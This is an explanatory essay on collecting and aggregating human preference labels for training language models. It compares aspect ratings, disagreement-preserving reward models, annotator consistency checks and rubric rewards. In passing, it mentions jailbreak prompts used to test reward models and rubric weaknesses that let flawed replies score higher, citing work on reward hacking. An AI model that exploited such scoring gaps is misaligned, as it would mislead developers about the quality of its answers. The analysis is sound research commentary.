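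Yu and colleagues collected corrections for only about 1,400 prompts, with an average of 2.65 corrected passages per reply. Human evaluators found errors about objects in 33.6 per cent of the original model's replies and 21.9 per cent of the trained model's. For errors of every kind, the figures were 74.7 and 55.5 per cent. A rival model that had learned from 10,000 preference labels still made errors in 72.6 per cent of its replies, but the two projects started from different models and Yu and colleagues made other changes to the training, so the difference may not be due to the type of data alone. Their model's scores for detailed description and complex reasoning also fell somewhat, so the training that improved accuracy may have weakened these abilities.

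### Rating several aspects

Marking passages suits errors that have a definite place in the text. Some projects have used ratings for qualities that belong to the whole reply. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, to rate about 256,000 replies. Each reply received separate scores from 1 to 5 for following instructions, truthfulness, honesty (expressing the right amount of uncertainty) and helpfulness. GPT-4 received a written description of what each score meant, along with four replies to the same prompt, and had to justify its scores. In a separate request, it critiqued each reply and gave it an overall score.

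Human contractors rated the replies in Nvidia's HelpSteer dataset. According to *HelpSteer* (2023), the researchers had been using an earlier dataset written by volunteers, whose replies were mostly helpful but sometimes inaccurate, incoherent, too simple or too long. They therefore asked the contractors to rate correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity as well as overall helpfulness, and gave them definitions and examples for the ratings. *ORBIT* (2026), a study of how to adjust several of a model's behaviours at once, reports that the dataset has 37,120 replies, each rated from 0 to 4 on all five qualities. The study uses three of these qualities as its targets.

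The ratings give some idea of what people mean by "helpful". In the successor dataset, *HelpSteer2* (2024), helpfulness had a correlation of 0.94 with correctness, up from 0.85 in the original, and 0.06 with verbosity, down from 0.26. The contractors may have regarded an incorrect reply as unhelpful almost by definition, in which case a separate question about helpfulness added little. But a good general impression could also have raised both ratings, and we can't tell from the correlation how much each explanation contributed. Asking about correctness may also have made the contractors pay more attention to it, which would be an advantage of separate questions even if the answers overlapped.

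### Per-aspect against overall labels

UltraFeedback contains both kinds of score for the same replies, so researchers can compare them. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) used direct preference optimisation to train an open model called TÜLU 2 on 14 preference datasets, and tested the results on 11 benchmarks. They used two versions of UltraFeedback, each with 60,908 pairs of replies. In one, the reply with the higher overall score counted as better, and in the other, the reply with the higher average of the four aspect scores did.

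| Benchmark category | Before preference training | Overall score | Average of aspect scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 55.4 | 55.6 | 55.3 |
| Reasoning | 47.8 | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Coding | 45.1 | 46.5 | 45.9 |
| Truthfulness | 56.6 | 67.6 | 69.3 |
| Safety | 91.8 | 92.1 | 91.9 |
| Following instructions | 44.2 | 51.1 | 52.8 |
| Average | 56.8 | 60.3 | 61.0 |

Aspect scores did better on average, but only by 0.7 points. Most of the improvement over the original model came from preference training of either kind. Aspect scores helped with reasoning, truthfulness and following instructions, and did slightly worse in the other three categories. Factuality, which the researchers measured with exam-style questions, hardly changed with any of the 14 datasets, so models seem to learn little new knowledge from preference labels, however developers collect them.

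Cui and colleagues had found a similar difference between reward models. One trained with aspect scores predicted human preferences correctly 71.0 per cent of the time, and one trained with overall scores 69.9 per cent. Most of the gap came from one of the four test datasets. They pointed out that GPT-4 rated aspects for four replies together but gave overall scores to one reply at a time, which may have made the aspect scores more consistent. Since Ivison and colleagues used the same scores, this could explain their result too.

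Some of the gain in truthfulness may also come from giving accuracy more weight. UltraFeedback's definition of helpfulness includes giving correct answers, and truthfulness is another of its four aspects, so averaging them counts accuracy at least twice. A developer could also give accuracy more weight in the instructions for an overall label.

Ivison and colleagues also note that training on 9,270 pairs from HelpSteer worked about as well as training on 158,530 pairs from Anthropic's early project, with average scores of 58.0 and 58.1. They take this as a sign that aspect ratings are efficient. The result is encouraging, but the datasets also differ in prompts, replies and annotators.

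Another of their results shows how an overall label can hide judgements about harm. Training on users' choices from Chatbot Arena made the model better at following instructions, but its safety score fell from 91.8 to 67.3 with the 2023 data and to 58.1 with the 2024 data. The researchers suggest that the site's volunteers tend to prefer more toxic replies. Some may just have disliked refusals. With a separate label for harm, a developer could have kept the volunteers' judgements of usefulness and taken judgements of harm from someone else.

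Coyne cites this study as evidence that separate labels work better. It gives some support to asking separate questions but did not test the rest of his proposal. GPT-4 answered every question in UltraFeedback, and the researchers averaged its answers before training. Under Coyne's proposal, experts would judge the facts, a representative sample would judge offensiveness, and each set of labels would be checked and merged differently.

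More recent evidence is indirect. In *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025) studied models trained over several rounds on their own new replies. With single preference labels, the replies drifted towards whichever features dominated the choices. The researchers had GPT-4o guess which features of style, tone, harmlessness, background knowledge and informativeness explained each label, then kept the mix of features steady in later rounds. Their model became more harmless and honest over the rounds, while models trained by the rival methods did not. This suggests that a single label loses something worth keeping, but the features were GPT-4o's guesses, and nobody had asked the original annotators for their reasons.

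Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, trained ten models to predict the choices in Anthropic's data. All ten scored below 0.74 on the measure used for the Sparrow classifiers. When the researchers added automatic measures of length, toxicity, refusal and relevance to the prompt, the best score rose to 0.84. Separating the qualities of a reply evidently helped to predict which one people would choose. But the added measures came from the text, not from the annotators, so the result cannot establish that annotators had these qualities in mind. The 2023 experiment by Wu and colleagues is still the closest of all these to a direct test with human labels.

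### Cost and mixed concepts

Asking separate questions did not take annotators longer in that experiment. Marking errors and giving overall preferences each took a worker about six minutes per question and cost $1.65. In that time, however, a worker marked errors in one answer or compared four, so error marking covered less text for the same money. Training with three reward models took only about 1 per cent longer than training with one. DeepMind kept costs down by training a single reward model to judge all of Sparrow's rules.

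Coyne accepts that separate processes need more computing and that, at some point, adding another won't be worthwhile. Recruitment may be the larger expense in his proposal, because paying nurses to check doses and drawing a random sample of the public would cost more than hiring crowdworkers. None of these experiments used nurses or a random sample. A developer could limit the expense by sending nurses only the medical replies and asking them only about accuracy.

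It is also unclear how finely to separate the judgements. Coyne himself says that helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness each combine several qualities, and that helpfulness breaks down into correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. "Harmful" covers both a dose that would injure a child and a remark that shames her parent. Even under a narrow rule against medical advice, raters have to decide what counts as advice.

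Coyne considers a question narrow enough when the same people are the right ones to answer every part of it, so developers don't need to divide qualities until they can't be divided further. A nurse can judge both the dose and how often to give it, so one label can cover both, but the remark about working parents needs a different judge.

No list of narrow questions will cover everything, so a general question remains useful for catching what they miss. When Glaese and colleagues had people try to make a model break the general rule against harm, at least 19 of the conversations contained harms that none of the specific rules covered. All of these harms involved misinformation or dangerous information.

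## The case for preserving disagreement between annotators

People can disagree about a narrow question as easily as a broad one. If 60 of 100 parents find Reply A's remark about fairness to other families insulting, Coyne would want the developers to keep that percentage, but most projects reduce such disagreement to a single label or number. A growing number of researchers think this discards information worth keeping, at least when the disagreement is about values or taste.

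*Position* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) separates this kind of disagreement from error. An annotator may choose differently from her colleagues because she was careless, misread the instructions or struggled with a faulty interface. Or she may have understood the task and cared more than they did about empathy or brevity. *Position* calls such legitimate differences "human label variation" and cites an analysis of two preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which annotators disagreed on over 30 per cent of the examples. Pure error accounted for fewer than a quarter of those cases.

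Averaging can hide this variation completely. If half the parents want a frank reply about the sick child and half want a gentle one, a Bradley-Terry model gives the two replies equal scores, as it would if no parent cared about the difference. A developer who saw only the scores might conclude that either reply is acceptable, although each would disappoint half the parents.

### What a reward model learns from people who disagree

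*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) analyses preference labels that depend on hidden context, which includes the annotator's identity and the criterion she applied. It proves that a reward model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks replies by Borda count, which is each reply's average win rate against the alternatives. The name comes from a voting method in which each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate earns a point for every rival ranked below it.

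The proof depends on a simple property of the Bradley-Terry loss. When the loss is at its lowest, the wins that the model predicts for each reply, added up over all its rivals, equal the wins that the reply had among the annotators:

sum of predicted win rates of A = sum of observed win rates of A

A reply with a higher score has a better predicted chance against every other reply, so its predicted total is higher. The order of the scores must therefore match the order of the observed totals. The theorem assumes unlimited labels, equally frequent comparisons of all pairs, and a model free to give any reply any score. It still holds with a common penalty on large scores.

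The fever case shows how odd the result can be if we add a Reply C, which has several errors and a passable style. Fifty-five per cent of the annotators judge by accuracy and rank the replies A, B, C. The other 45 per cent judge by style and rank them B, C, A. Each row below gives the share of annotators who prefer that reply to each alternative.

| Reply | Against A | Against B | Against C | Total |
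|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.10 |
| B | 0.45 | – | 1.00 | 1.45 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.00 | – | 0.45 |

B comes first, although 55 per cent of annotators prefer A to each alternative. If we fit the Bradley-Terry model to these figures, B's score is about 0.53 higher than A's, and A's is about 0.99 higher than C's. The model then predicts that 63 per cent of annotators prefer B to A, when only 45 per cent do. Neither group ranks the options in the model's order (B, A, C).

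Without C, A wins by 55 to 45. C is nobody's favourite, but everyone prefers B to it, and those wins raise B's score. The outcome therefore depends on which replies the developers happened to show and how often they paired them. In this example, annotators would have to compare A with B 4.5 times as often as each of the other pairs for A's score to equal B's.

Choosing B has some merit, because everyone ranks it first or second, while 45 per cent of annotators put A last. If the dispute were about layout, B would be a sensible compromise. But the developers never chose a compromise rule, and they can't tell from the labels whether the annotators disagreed about layout or a child's medicine. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that developers could apply other voting rules to the same percentages. Under the Copeland rule, which counts how many rivals each reply beats by a majority, A would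 win.

Borda count also gives annotators a reason to lie. If the accuracy group claimed to prefer C, the least accurate reply, to B, the totals would become 1.10 for A, 0.90 for B and 1.00 for C, and A, the most accurate reply, would win. A crowdworker who judges one pair at a time is unlikely to try this, but an organised group that knew how the training worked might.

Comparisons also leave out how much each person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US subsidy for poorer students. Suppose the information is worth 10 points to the 20 per cent who need it and minus 1 point to everyone else. Including it would benefit users by 1.2 points on average, but only 20 per cent of them would choose the answer that includes it, so training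 would teach the chatbot to leave it out. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover such averages from choices alone, because different strengths of feeling can produce identical labels.

Pooling does less damage when the hidden context is only noise. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that the pooled ranking normally matches the ranking by average value if random slips affect every reply in the same way. Values and tastes rarely affect every reply in the same way. For example, whether an annotator is religious matters little when she judges a recipe but a great deal when she judges advice about a funeral.

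### Learning a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed a reward model that gives each reply a range of possible scores. In one version, the model outputs an average score μ and a spread σ for each reply, and the chance that an annotator prefers A to B is

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns its input into a probability. If A's average is one point higher than B's and both spreads are 0.5, the probability is about 92 per cent. If both spreads are 2, it falls to about 64 per cent. A reply that some people love and others hate can therefore have a high average together with a warning that opinions differ.

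They tested the idea on Anthropic's early data, which has separate labels for helpfulness and harm. At first, the reward models could predict from the prompt which question the annotators had answered, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data using the other question. They then tested the reward models on pairs of replies to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful reply. Each pair had one harmful reply and one safe one.

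| Reward model | Scored the harmful reply higher | Identified the more helpful reply |
|---|---|---|
| Single score, helpfulness labels only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score, harmlessness labels only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score, both sets of labels | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Range of scores, judged by the average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Range of scores, judged by the low end | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The benefit came from using the low end of each reply's range, which penalised replies that one set of labels favoured and the other condemned. Learning a range but judging by the average made the jailbreak result worse. The range could also be used to detect that the labels were mixed. In the version with μ and σ, the text of the replies explained 53 per cent of the variation in scores when the two sets of labels were mixed, against 89 and 77 per cent when they were separate. The researchers scored ready-made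 replies and did not train a chatbot, so the figures show only what such a reward model would encourage.

This kind of caution makes sense for instructions on committing a crime, but less so for moral opinions, because it penalises any reply that a sizeable group dislikes. Reply B, with its kind words to parents who have to work, might lose to a reply that avoids the subject. A spread also doesn't show who disagrees, which a developer needs to know before deciding whose view should count.

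### Choosing a jury

Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) made that decision explicit in *Jury Learning*. They worked on software that detects toxic online comments, and they report that over a third of annotators typically disagree with a verdict that a comment is toxic. A standard system learns the majority's verdict, but theirs predicts how each annotator in the dataset would label a new comment, much as a film website predicts a viewer's ratings.

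The developer then chooses the makeup of the jury, such as six men and six women divided equally among four ethnic groups. The system draws annotators who fit this description, predicts their verdicts and averages them. It repeats this process many times and reports the median result. It can also find the smallest change in the jury's membership that would reverse the decision.

Eighteen moderators of online communities designed juries with 2.9 times the share of non-White members and 31.5 times the share of non-binary members that the original dataset would have supplied. Using these juries changed the verdict on 14 per cent of comments. The system predicted individual jurors' ratings with an average error of 0.62 points, against 1.05 for a standard model trained only on the combined ratings.

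The choice of jury matters, though the 14 per cent figure doesn't show whether the new verdicts were better. Gordon and colleagues argue that many disputes about harassment have no answer that everyone could accept, so somebody has to decide whose view prevails. Their method makes that decision visible but still leaves it with the developer. The "jurors" are also predictions, so they cannot talk to one another or change their minds.

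### Protecting the worst-served group

A developer who doesn't want to choose a jury could instead aim to leave no group badly served. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) takes this from the egalitarian rule in social choice theory, the study of how to combine people's preferences. Training fits a separate reward function for each group, then looks for the language model that maximises

(average reward of the worst-off group) − β × (distance from the original model)

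where β sets the strength of the usual penalty for drifting. The rule gives a small group the same protection as a large one, so the poorer students in the Pell Grant example would no longer depend on the majority's goodwill.

The rule is hard to apply because it compares scores between groups. Suppose the accuracy group's scores for A, B and C are 10, 7 and 0, and the style group's are 0, 10 and 6. The lowest score for each reply is then 0, 7 and 0, so the rule selects B. Now add 10 to all the style group's scores. Every Bradley-Terry prediction stays the same, but the lowest scores are now 10, 7 and 0, so the rule selects A. Developers therefore can't line up the two groups' scales from the comparisons alone and need some other way to do it.

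Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. A group that found any mention of vaccination intolerable could end up the worst served on every medical question.

### Collecting disagreement in the first place

All of these methods need data from people who had the chance to disagree. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, found that ordinary preference data often doesn't give them that chance. In their example, a user writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others would prefer a secular one. If all the replies on offer are secular, a religious annotator can only pick the one she dislikes least, and her label will look like everyone else's.

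The team, mostly from Meta, surveyed nationally representative samples totalling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts and chose among four replies to each. The main analysis used two dimensions from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other runs from an emphasis on economic and physical security ("survival") to one on individual autonomy ("self-expression").

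In every country, people's choices centred on balanced replies but spread in all directions. The researchers also collected answers to the same prompts from 21 language models and had GPT-4o classify them. In English, nearly all the models leaned towards secular and self-expression values, which matched only 41 per cent of people's preferences. This leaning was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models shifted the other way in Hindi.

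Developers usually get the replies for a comparison by sampling the same model several times. On average, only 15 per cent of sets of four such replies included a traditional one, and 30 per cent included a survival-oriented one. When the researchers asked a model to write four replies "that represent diverse values", without naming the values, these figures rose to 60 and 53 per cent.

Fine-tuning a model to favour any of the four values hardly changed it when the training data used ordinary replies. When the data used the varied replies, an AI judge preferred the trained model to the original about 70 to 90 per cent of the time. The same judge had labelled the training data, so this tests whether a model can learn such preferences from the data, not whether people with those values would like the results.

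Zhang and colleagues used the method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged replies to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how opinion divides on a single question. Anthropic's early dataset had only one annotator per prompt. For 44 per cent of the comparisons, annotators explained their choice in writing, which may help researchers distinguish disagreements about values from disagreements about the length of a reply. But the replies were meant to differ in values, so the dataset may overstate how often values decide people's choices in ordinary use.

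The form of the label also affects how much disagreement the data preserves. *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation* (Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two policies, one on abortion and one on traffic, that both have 60 per cent approval. A yes-or-no question would make the two look alike, but a finer scale might show that opinions on abortion cluster at the extremes while those on traffic stay near the middle.

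Researchers asked 39 crowdworkers in Thailand to answer 1,020 questions about social attitudes on an 11-point scale, then tested how well a few people's answers predicted the spread of answers in a separate group. With yes-or-no answers, a trained predictor did little better than a simple average. With five-point answers, it needed about 44 per cent fewer people to match the average, and with 11-point answers, 54 per cent fewer. The questions were about attitudes rather than AI replies, so the exact percentages may not carry over. But the result suggests that Anthropic lost useful information by reducing its eight-point marks to a choice between A and B.

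### Personal reward models

A developer might also drop the single score for everybody. A personal reward model scores a reply based on the user as well as the prompt, so the same reply can score well for one parent and badly for another. Few users will label enough replies to train such a model on their labels alone. Even in the Community Alignment dataset, the median annotator made only 67 comparisons. The model therefore has to learn mostly from other people's labels and adjust for each user. A team led by Rajiv Movva did this by giving each user individual weights on a shared set of qualities, such as length.

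Another method is to describe the user to a general reward model in words. Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *EVALUESTEER* with a benchmark that varies values and style separately. They had GPT-4o write two replies from opposing points of view to each of 24 prompts, such as whether family is important. GPT-4o then rewrote every reply in 16 styles, covering each combination of long or short, easy or hard to read, confident or hesitant, and warm or cold.

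The benchmark also has 288 invented users, each combining one of 18 sets of values, taken from real answers to the World Values Survey, with one of the 16 styles. Each user's profile has about 200 statements about values and four about style. Six AI models read a profile and two replies, then picked the reply that this user should prefer. The benchmark has 165,888 pairs across all the combinations.

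The best model was right 42 per cent of the time without a profile and about 75 per cent with a full one. Accuracy exceeded 99 per cent with only the relevant parts of the profile, but the researchers had kept only conversations that GPT-4.1, a strong model, answered perfectly under those conditions. The 75 per cent figure is more informative, and it suggests that the models could apply a stated value but had trouble finding it among 200 others. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be better at this.

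In some pairs, one reply matched the user's values in a style she disliked, and the other had her preferred style but fitted her values less well. Without instructions about which mattered more, all six models favoured style, by an average of about 33 percentage points. They still did so when the profile had four statements about values and four about style, so the number of value statements doesn't explain the preference.

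A parent who wanted a warm reply and cared a great deal about fairness to other families might therefore get the warmth without the fairness. Whether this is a mistake depends on which the parent would give up first. Human checkers confirmed that nearly all the replies they sampled expressed the intended values and styles, but the users were invented, so nobody could ask them about this trade-off. A company that uses such a model should at least ask its users, since otherwise the model will determine the trade-off for them.

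### Differences in taste

Disagreement is easiest to justify preserving in matters of taste, because a reader who likes plain sentences is no more mistaken than one who likes ornate ones. Taste is also where a reward model can reduce variety the most. Suppose 60 per cent of annotators prefer lush prose in short stories and 40 per cent prefer spare prose. The Bradley-Terry gap between the two styles is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, which fairly reflects the modest majority.

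Reinforcement learning then magnifies the gap. When developers maximise reward with a drift penalty of weight β, the ideal result multiplies the original probability of each reply by exp(score/β) and rescales the total to 1. If the original model wrote lush and spare stories equally often, the trained model writes lush ones 60 per cent of the time when β is 1 and about 98 per cent of the time when β is 0.1. Real training may stop well short of the ideal, but it pushes the model in this direction. In the same way, an image generator trained on people's choices between bright and muted pictures can end up producing almost no muted ones, even if 40 per cent of people preferred them.

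AI judges have stylistic preferences. Without a user profile, most of the models Ghate and colleagues tested favoured replies that were long, cold and hard to read, though Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred short ones. Developers who use such judges to label stories will probably get a more uniform style than they would with human annotators. Varied candidate replies also matter, since annotators can't reward a style that no reply uses.

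In his 1757 essay "Of the Standard of Taste", the philosopher David Hume argued that the standard of taste is the joint verdict of practised and unprejudiced critics, but that some differences between good critics are blameless. He suggested that a reader might favour Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty. On this view, a poet's label on whether a metaphor works should count for more than a hurried crowdworker's, but the poet has no special authority over someone who prefers comic verse.

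The early labels on story continuations fit this picture only loosely. When Ziegler and colleagues asked for the happiest continuation, their researchers agreed with one another much more often than the annotators did. The researchers had defined the task, so they may have shared a clearer idea of "happy". They were not literary critics, and they weren't asked which continuation was best written. Experts can agree because they perceive better, but also because they work in the same place or have read the same books.

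A developer could keep the two kinds of judgement apart by asking writers or illustrators about craft and asking users what they enjoy. A jury of poets could then score a poem's rhythm without deciding whether every poem should rhyme. Some choices may not reflect a stable preference, so it would be worth showing people the same pair twice before treating a choice as part of their taste.

### Disagreement about facts

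These arguments don't justify letting users choose their own facts. In the example with three replies, a personal reward model would give the style group Reply B, including its error about the medicine. Those parents like B for its warmth and layout, and would presumably be alarmed to learn that it was wrong. A correction of the kind that Yu and colleagues collected would serve them better. The style group would keep the warmth and layout, and the accuracy group would have no reason to rank the corrected reply below A.

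For factual questions, developers usually want to find the most reliable answer among conflicting labels. A simple majority vote is not always the best way to do this. Suppose a nurse is right about medicines 90 per cent of the time and two crowdworkers are each right 60 per cent of the time. If all three judge independently, their majority is right about 79 per cent of the time, so the developer should use the nurse's label alone.

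In *Crowd-PrefRL*, Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024) estimate each annotator's reliability without knowing any of the right answers. They measure how each annotator's choices vary with everyone else's and give more weight to those who fit the common pattern. They tested this method on simulated crowds of 7, 11 and 15 people, most with error rates between 15 and 40 per cent, who compared the movements of simulated robots. The weighted labels usually trained better robots than majority votes did, especially when some members were much more reliable than others. The method could also identify a minority who consistently judged by a different goal.

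It assumes that most people share one true standard and that they make mistakes independently. The first assumption is reasonable for questions about a dose but wrong for questions about a funeral or a poem. The second can fail even for a dose. If Reply B's error is a common misconception, most annotators will miss it and the nurse who catches it will look unreliable, so it would be better for the developer to know in advance that she is a nurse.

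Careful annotators can also disagree about facts. Gordon and colleagues mention a project in which three professional fact-checkers all agreed on only half of the web pages they examined, and they list medical diagnosis among the tasks on which experts often differ. Such disagreement among qualified people is evidence that the answer is uncertain, and every user should be told about that uncertainty, whatever they would like to be true. Xu and colleagues suggest the courts as an example to follow, since they issue one binding ruling and publish the dissenting opinions with it.

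The question of whether it is wrong to send the girl to school is harder to classify. If moral questions have correct answers, a model that gives each parent the verdict she already favours is flattering her, as it would be if it adjusted the dose to suit her. If they depend on people's own values, giving everyone the same verdict imposes some people's values on the rest. A developer who doesn't want to choose between these views can have the model tell every parent about both the argument about fairness and the difficulty of missing work, and adapt only its tone to the person asking.

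## The case for relying less on preference labels

Preserving disagreement makes sense only if annotators hold the views that their labels record. A parent who marks Reply A's remark about fairness as insulting on Monday might see nothing wrong with the remark on Thursday, but a developer with only Monday's label would treat that label as her opinion. Some researchers therefore want developers to test labels before merging them. A more radical proposal would replace most labels with automatic checks for facts, written principles for moral questions and lists of criteria for the rest.

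### Answers without opinions

Survey researchers have long known that people answer questions on which they have no opinion. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people's answers to the same political question changed almost at random from one interview to the next. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that AI annotation has the same problem, especially on questions about values. They want developers to establish that a label measures a preference before deciding how to combine it with other labels.

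One classification divides annotators' responses into four kinds. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no preference but has to choose. A constructed preference is one the annotator forms on the spot from whatever catches her attention, so different wording might produce a different answer. A measurement artefact comes from a fault in the process, such as an annotator misreading the reply. A genuine preference reflects what the annotator values, and usually stays much the same when the question is repeated or reworded.

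A developer should discard non-attitudes or give them little weight, ask better questions where people form their preferences while answering, and fix the labelling task where it produces artefacts. Methods for preserving disagreement, such as personal reward models, are justified only for genuine preferences, because a model trained on the labels of someone with no preference would learn noise.

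A developer can tell the kinds apart by showing annotators the same item twice, rewording it, reversing the order of the replies, or asking several questions about the same value. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5 per cent of the items in a job of 10,000 labels would add $250 to a budget of $5,000. Repetition won't catch the fragmentation that Coyne describes, because each annotator can apply their own idea of "helpful" consistently. The developer would have to interview the annotators or ask narrower questions to find it.

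### Rating the same thing twice

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two existing datasets, one of which, PRISM, contains people's scores for chatbot replies on a 100-point scale. Among 683 pairs of nearly identical items scored by the same person, 136 (20 per cent) had scores at least 15 points apart. In a wider check of 43,933 pairs the rate was 55 per cent, so the figure depends heavily on which pairs count as repeats. Some of the differences may also have been justified, since the prompt or the reply differed slightly in 71 of the 136 pairs.

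The researchers then kept only the 44 cases in which the prompt, the reply and the model were identical, and sorted them by hand.

| Kind of response | Cases | Example | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A friendly reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Measurement artefact | 4 | A reply that only repeated the user's question | 47, 1 |
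| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | Agreement that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 63, 85 |

These cases support the argument about values less than we might expect. All 25 non-attitudes concerned greetings, thanks or factual questions. Only four of the 44 cases involved contested values, and the researchers classed three as constructed preferences and one as genuine. They also considered the type of content when sorting, so the link between content and category partly reflects their method. Because they sorted only inconsistent answers, we can't use the table to estimate what share of all labels are non-attitudes.

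Scores may also be less stable than choices. Ziegler and colleagues stopped using ratings from 1 to 10 partly because the ratings drifted. Someone who scores a greeting 10 one day and 100 the next might still pick the same reply from a pair on both days.

The second dataset, *PluriHarms* (2026), has 150 requests to an AI, each rated for harmfulness by 100 people. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of requests that they considered the same request in different words. A person's two ratings for a pair were within 15 points of each other 71 per cent of the time and more than 30 points apart 17 per cent of the time. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls while ignoring alarms, but 0 to a request for a plan to suppress the reactor's automatic shutdown.

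Gaps of more than 30 points were common for the reactor requests (24 per cent) and for a pair about finding weaknesses in software (22 per cent), but rare for a pair about the education of Goldman Sachs executives (5 per cent). Most annotators probably knew too little about reactors to judge the danger and went by how alarming the words sounded. If so, the remedy is to ask people who know the subject, as Coyne recommends for facts.

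### Removing inconsistent annotators

The study claims that removing inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6 per cent of prompts. To test this, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and took a majority vote on whether it was harmful, counting a rating above 50 as a yes. Drawing only from the more consistent half of annotators, instead of from all of them, changed the verdict for 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it for 11.

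These counts are hard to reconcile with the headline figure of 18.6 per cent. Seventeen of 150 prompts is 11.3 per cent. Adding the 11 gives 28, or 18.7 per cent, but those 11 changed when the researchers removed the *consistent* annotators. Ghafouri and colleagues don't state what the 18.6 per cent is a share of, so the count of 17 is safer to rely on.

The more consistent half also rated prompts as more harmful, by an average of 13 points. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as a sign that inconsistency makes pooled labels too permissive, an effect that a standard model of random error would not capture. But the gap could also come from how they measure inconsistency. They compare how much a person's ratings vary within one subject, such as privacy, with how much they vary across random sets of prompts. PluriHarms deliberately includes both mild and serious requests, so an annotator who rates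 a mild privacy question 10 and a serious breach 90 can count as less consistent than one who rates both 90. Removing the first annotator would raise the average and could reverse some verdicts, although she may be the better judge.

Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering labels this way produces a better reward model, and they don't want developers to abandon RLHF. Their results are a good reason to include repeated questions in new datasets, but a weaker reason to discard half the annotators from an old one.

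### Checking facts automatically

Developers can train a model on some facts without collecting anyone's preferences. They can give the model a problem with a known answer, have a program extract the model's final answer, and set the reward to 1 if it matches and 0 if it doesn't. This method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, suits mathematics and programming, where the answer is checked by running the code. Warmth and layout cannot affect the result. For the fever question, a program could compare the dose in each reply with a table of safe doses by weight, and Reply B would get no reward if its error was in the dose.

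Most replies mix claims that a program can check with others that it can't. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a fixed check when a program can extract the relevant content and match it to a known target, and an AI judge when the verdict depends on understanding language. The judge compares the reply with a reference text. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026), the AI judge decides for each criterion whether it needs to run code first.

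Many factual claims still can't be checked exactly. *Judging the Judges: Confidence and Disagreement in Rubrics as Rewards* (2026) points out that exact checks don't exist for open-ended medical and scientific questions. A table can confirm a dose, but not whether it is sensible to wait until morning when the child is also drowsy. A check of the final answer also ignores the statements leading up to it. *V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models to answer questions about images, therefore combines a reward for the right answer with a score for the statements that support it.

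### How principles and rubrics produce a reward

In this field, a constitution is a written set of principles for how a model should behave. To turn it into preference labels, a developer has a language model write several replies to a prompt, then asks an AI judge which reply best fits the principles. The judge's choice replaces the annotator's. As *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) explains, the developer can train a reward model on these labels or use the judge's verdicts directly as rewards. In Coyne's terms, this looks most like extension, with the AI judge standing in for the designers.

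A rubric divides the judgement into parts. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual form, in which each prompt has its own list of criteria with weights, positive for things a reply should do and negative for things it should avoid. An AI judge decides whether each criterion holds, and the reward is

reward = (sum of the weights of all criteria that hold) / (sum of the positive weights)

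with results below 0 raised to 0 and results above 1 lowered to 1. A rubric for the fever question might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about the medicine are correct | 4 | Yes | No |
| Advises keeping the child at home | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Is kind to a parent who has to work | 2 | No | Yes |
| Has a clear layout | 2 | No | Yes |
| Scolds the parent | −2 | Yes | No |

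Reply A gets (4 + 2 − 2)/10, or 0.4, and Reply B gets (2 + 2 + 2)/10, or 0.6. The reply with the wrong fact still scores higher, even though accuracy has twice the weight of any other criterion. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) identifies this as a general weakness of weighted sums, because a reply that fails a critical criterion can make up the lost points on easier ones.

The result also depends on a moral judgement, because the two replies would tie at 0.6 if the AI judge decided that A's remark about fairness was not scolding. But with a rubric, unlike a preference label, the developer can see which verdict made the difference, and can dispute it or raise the weight on accuracy.

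### Claude's constitution as a list of criteria

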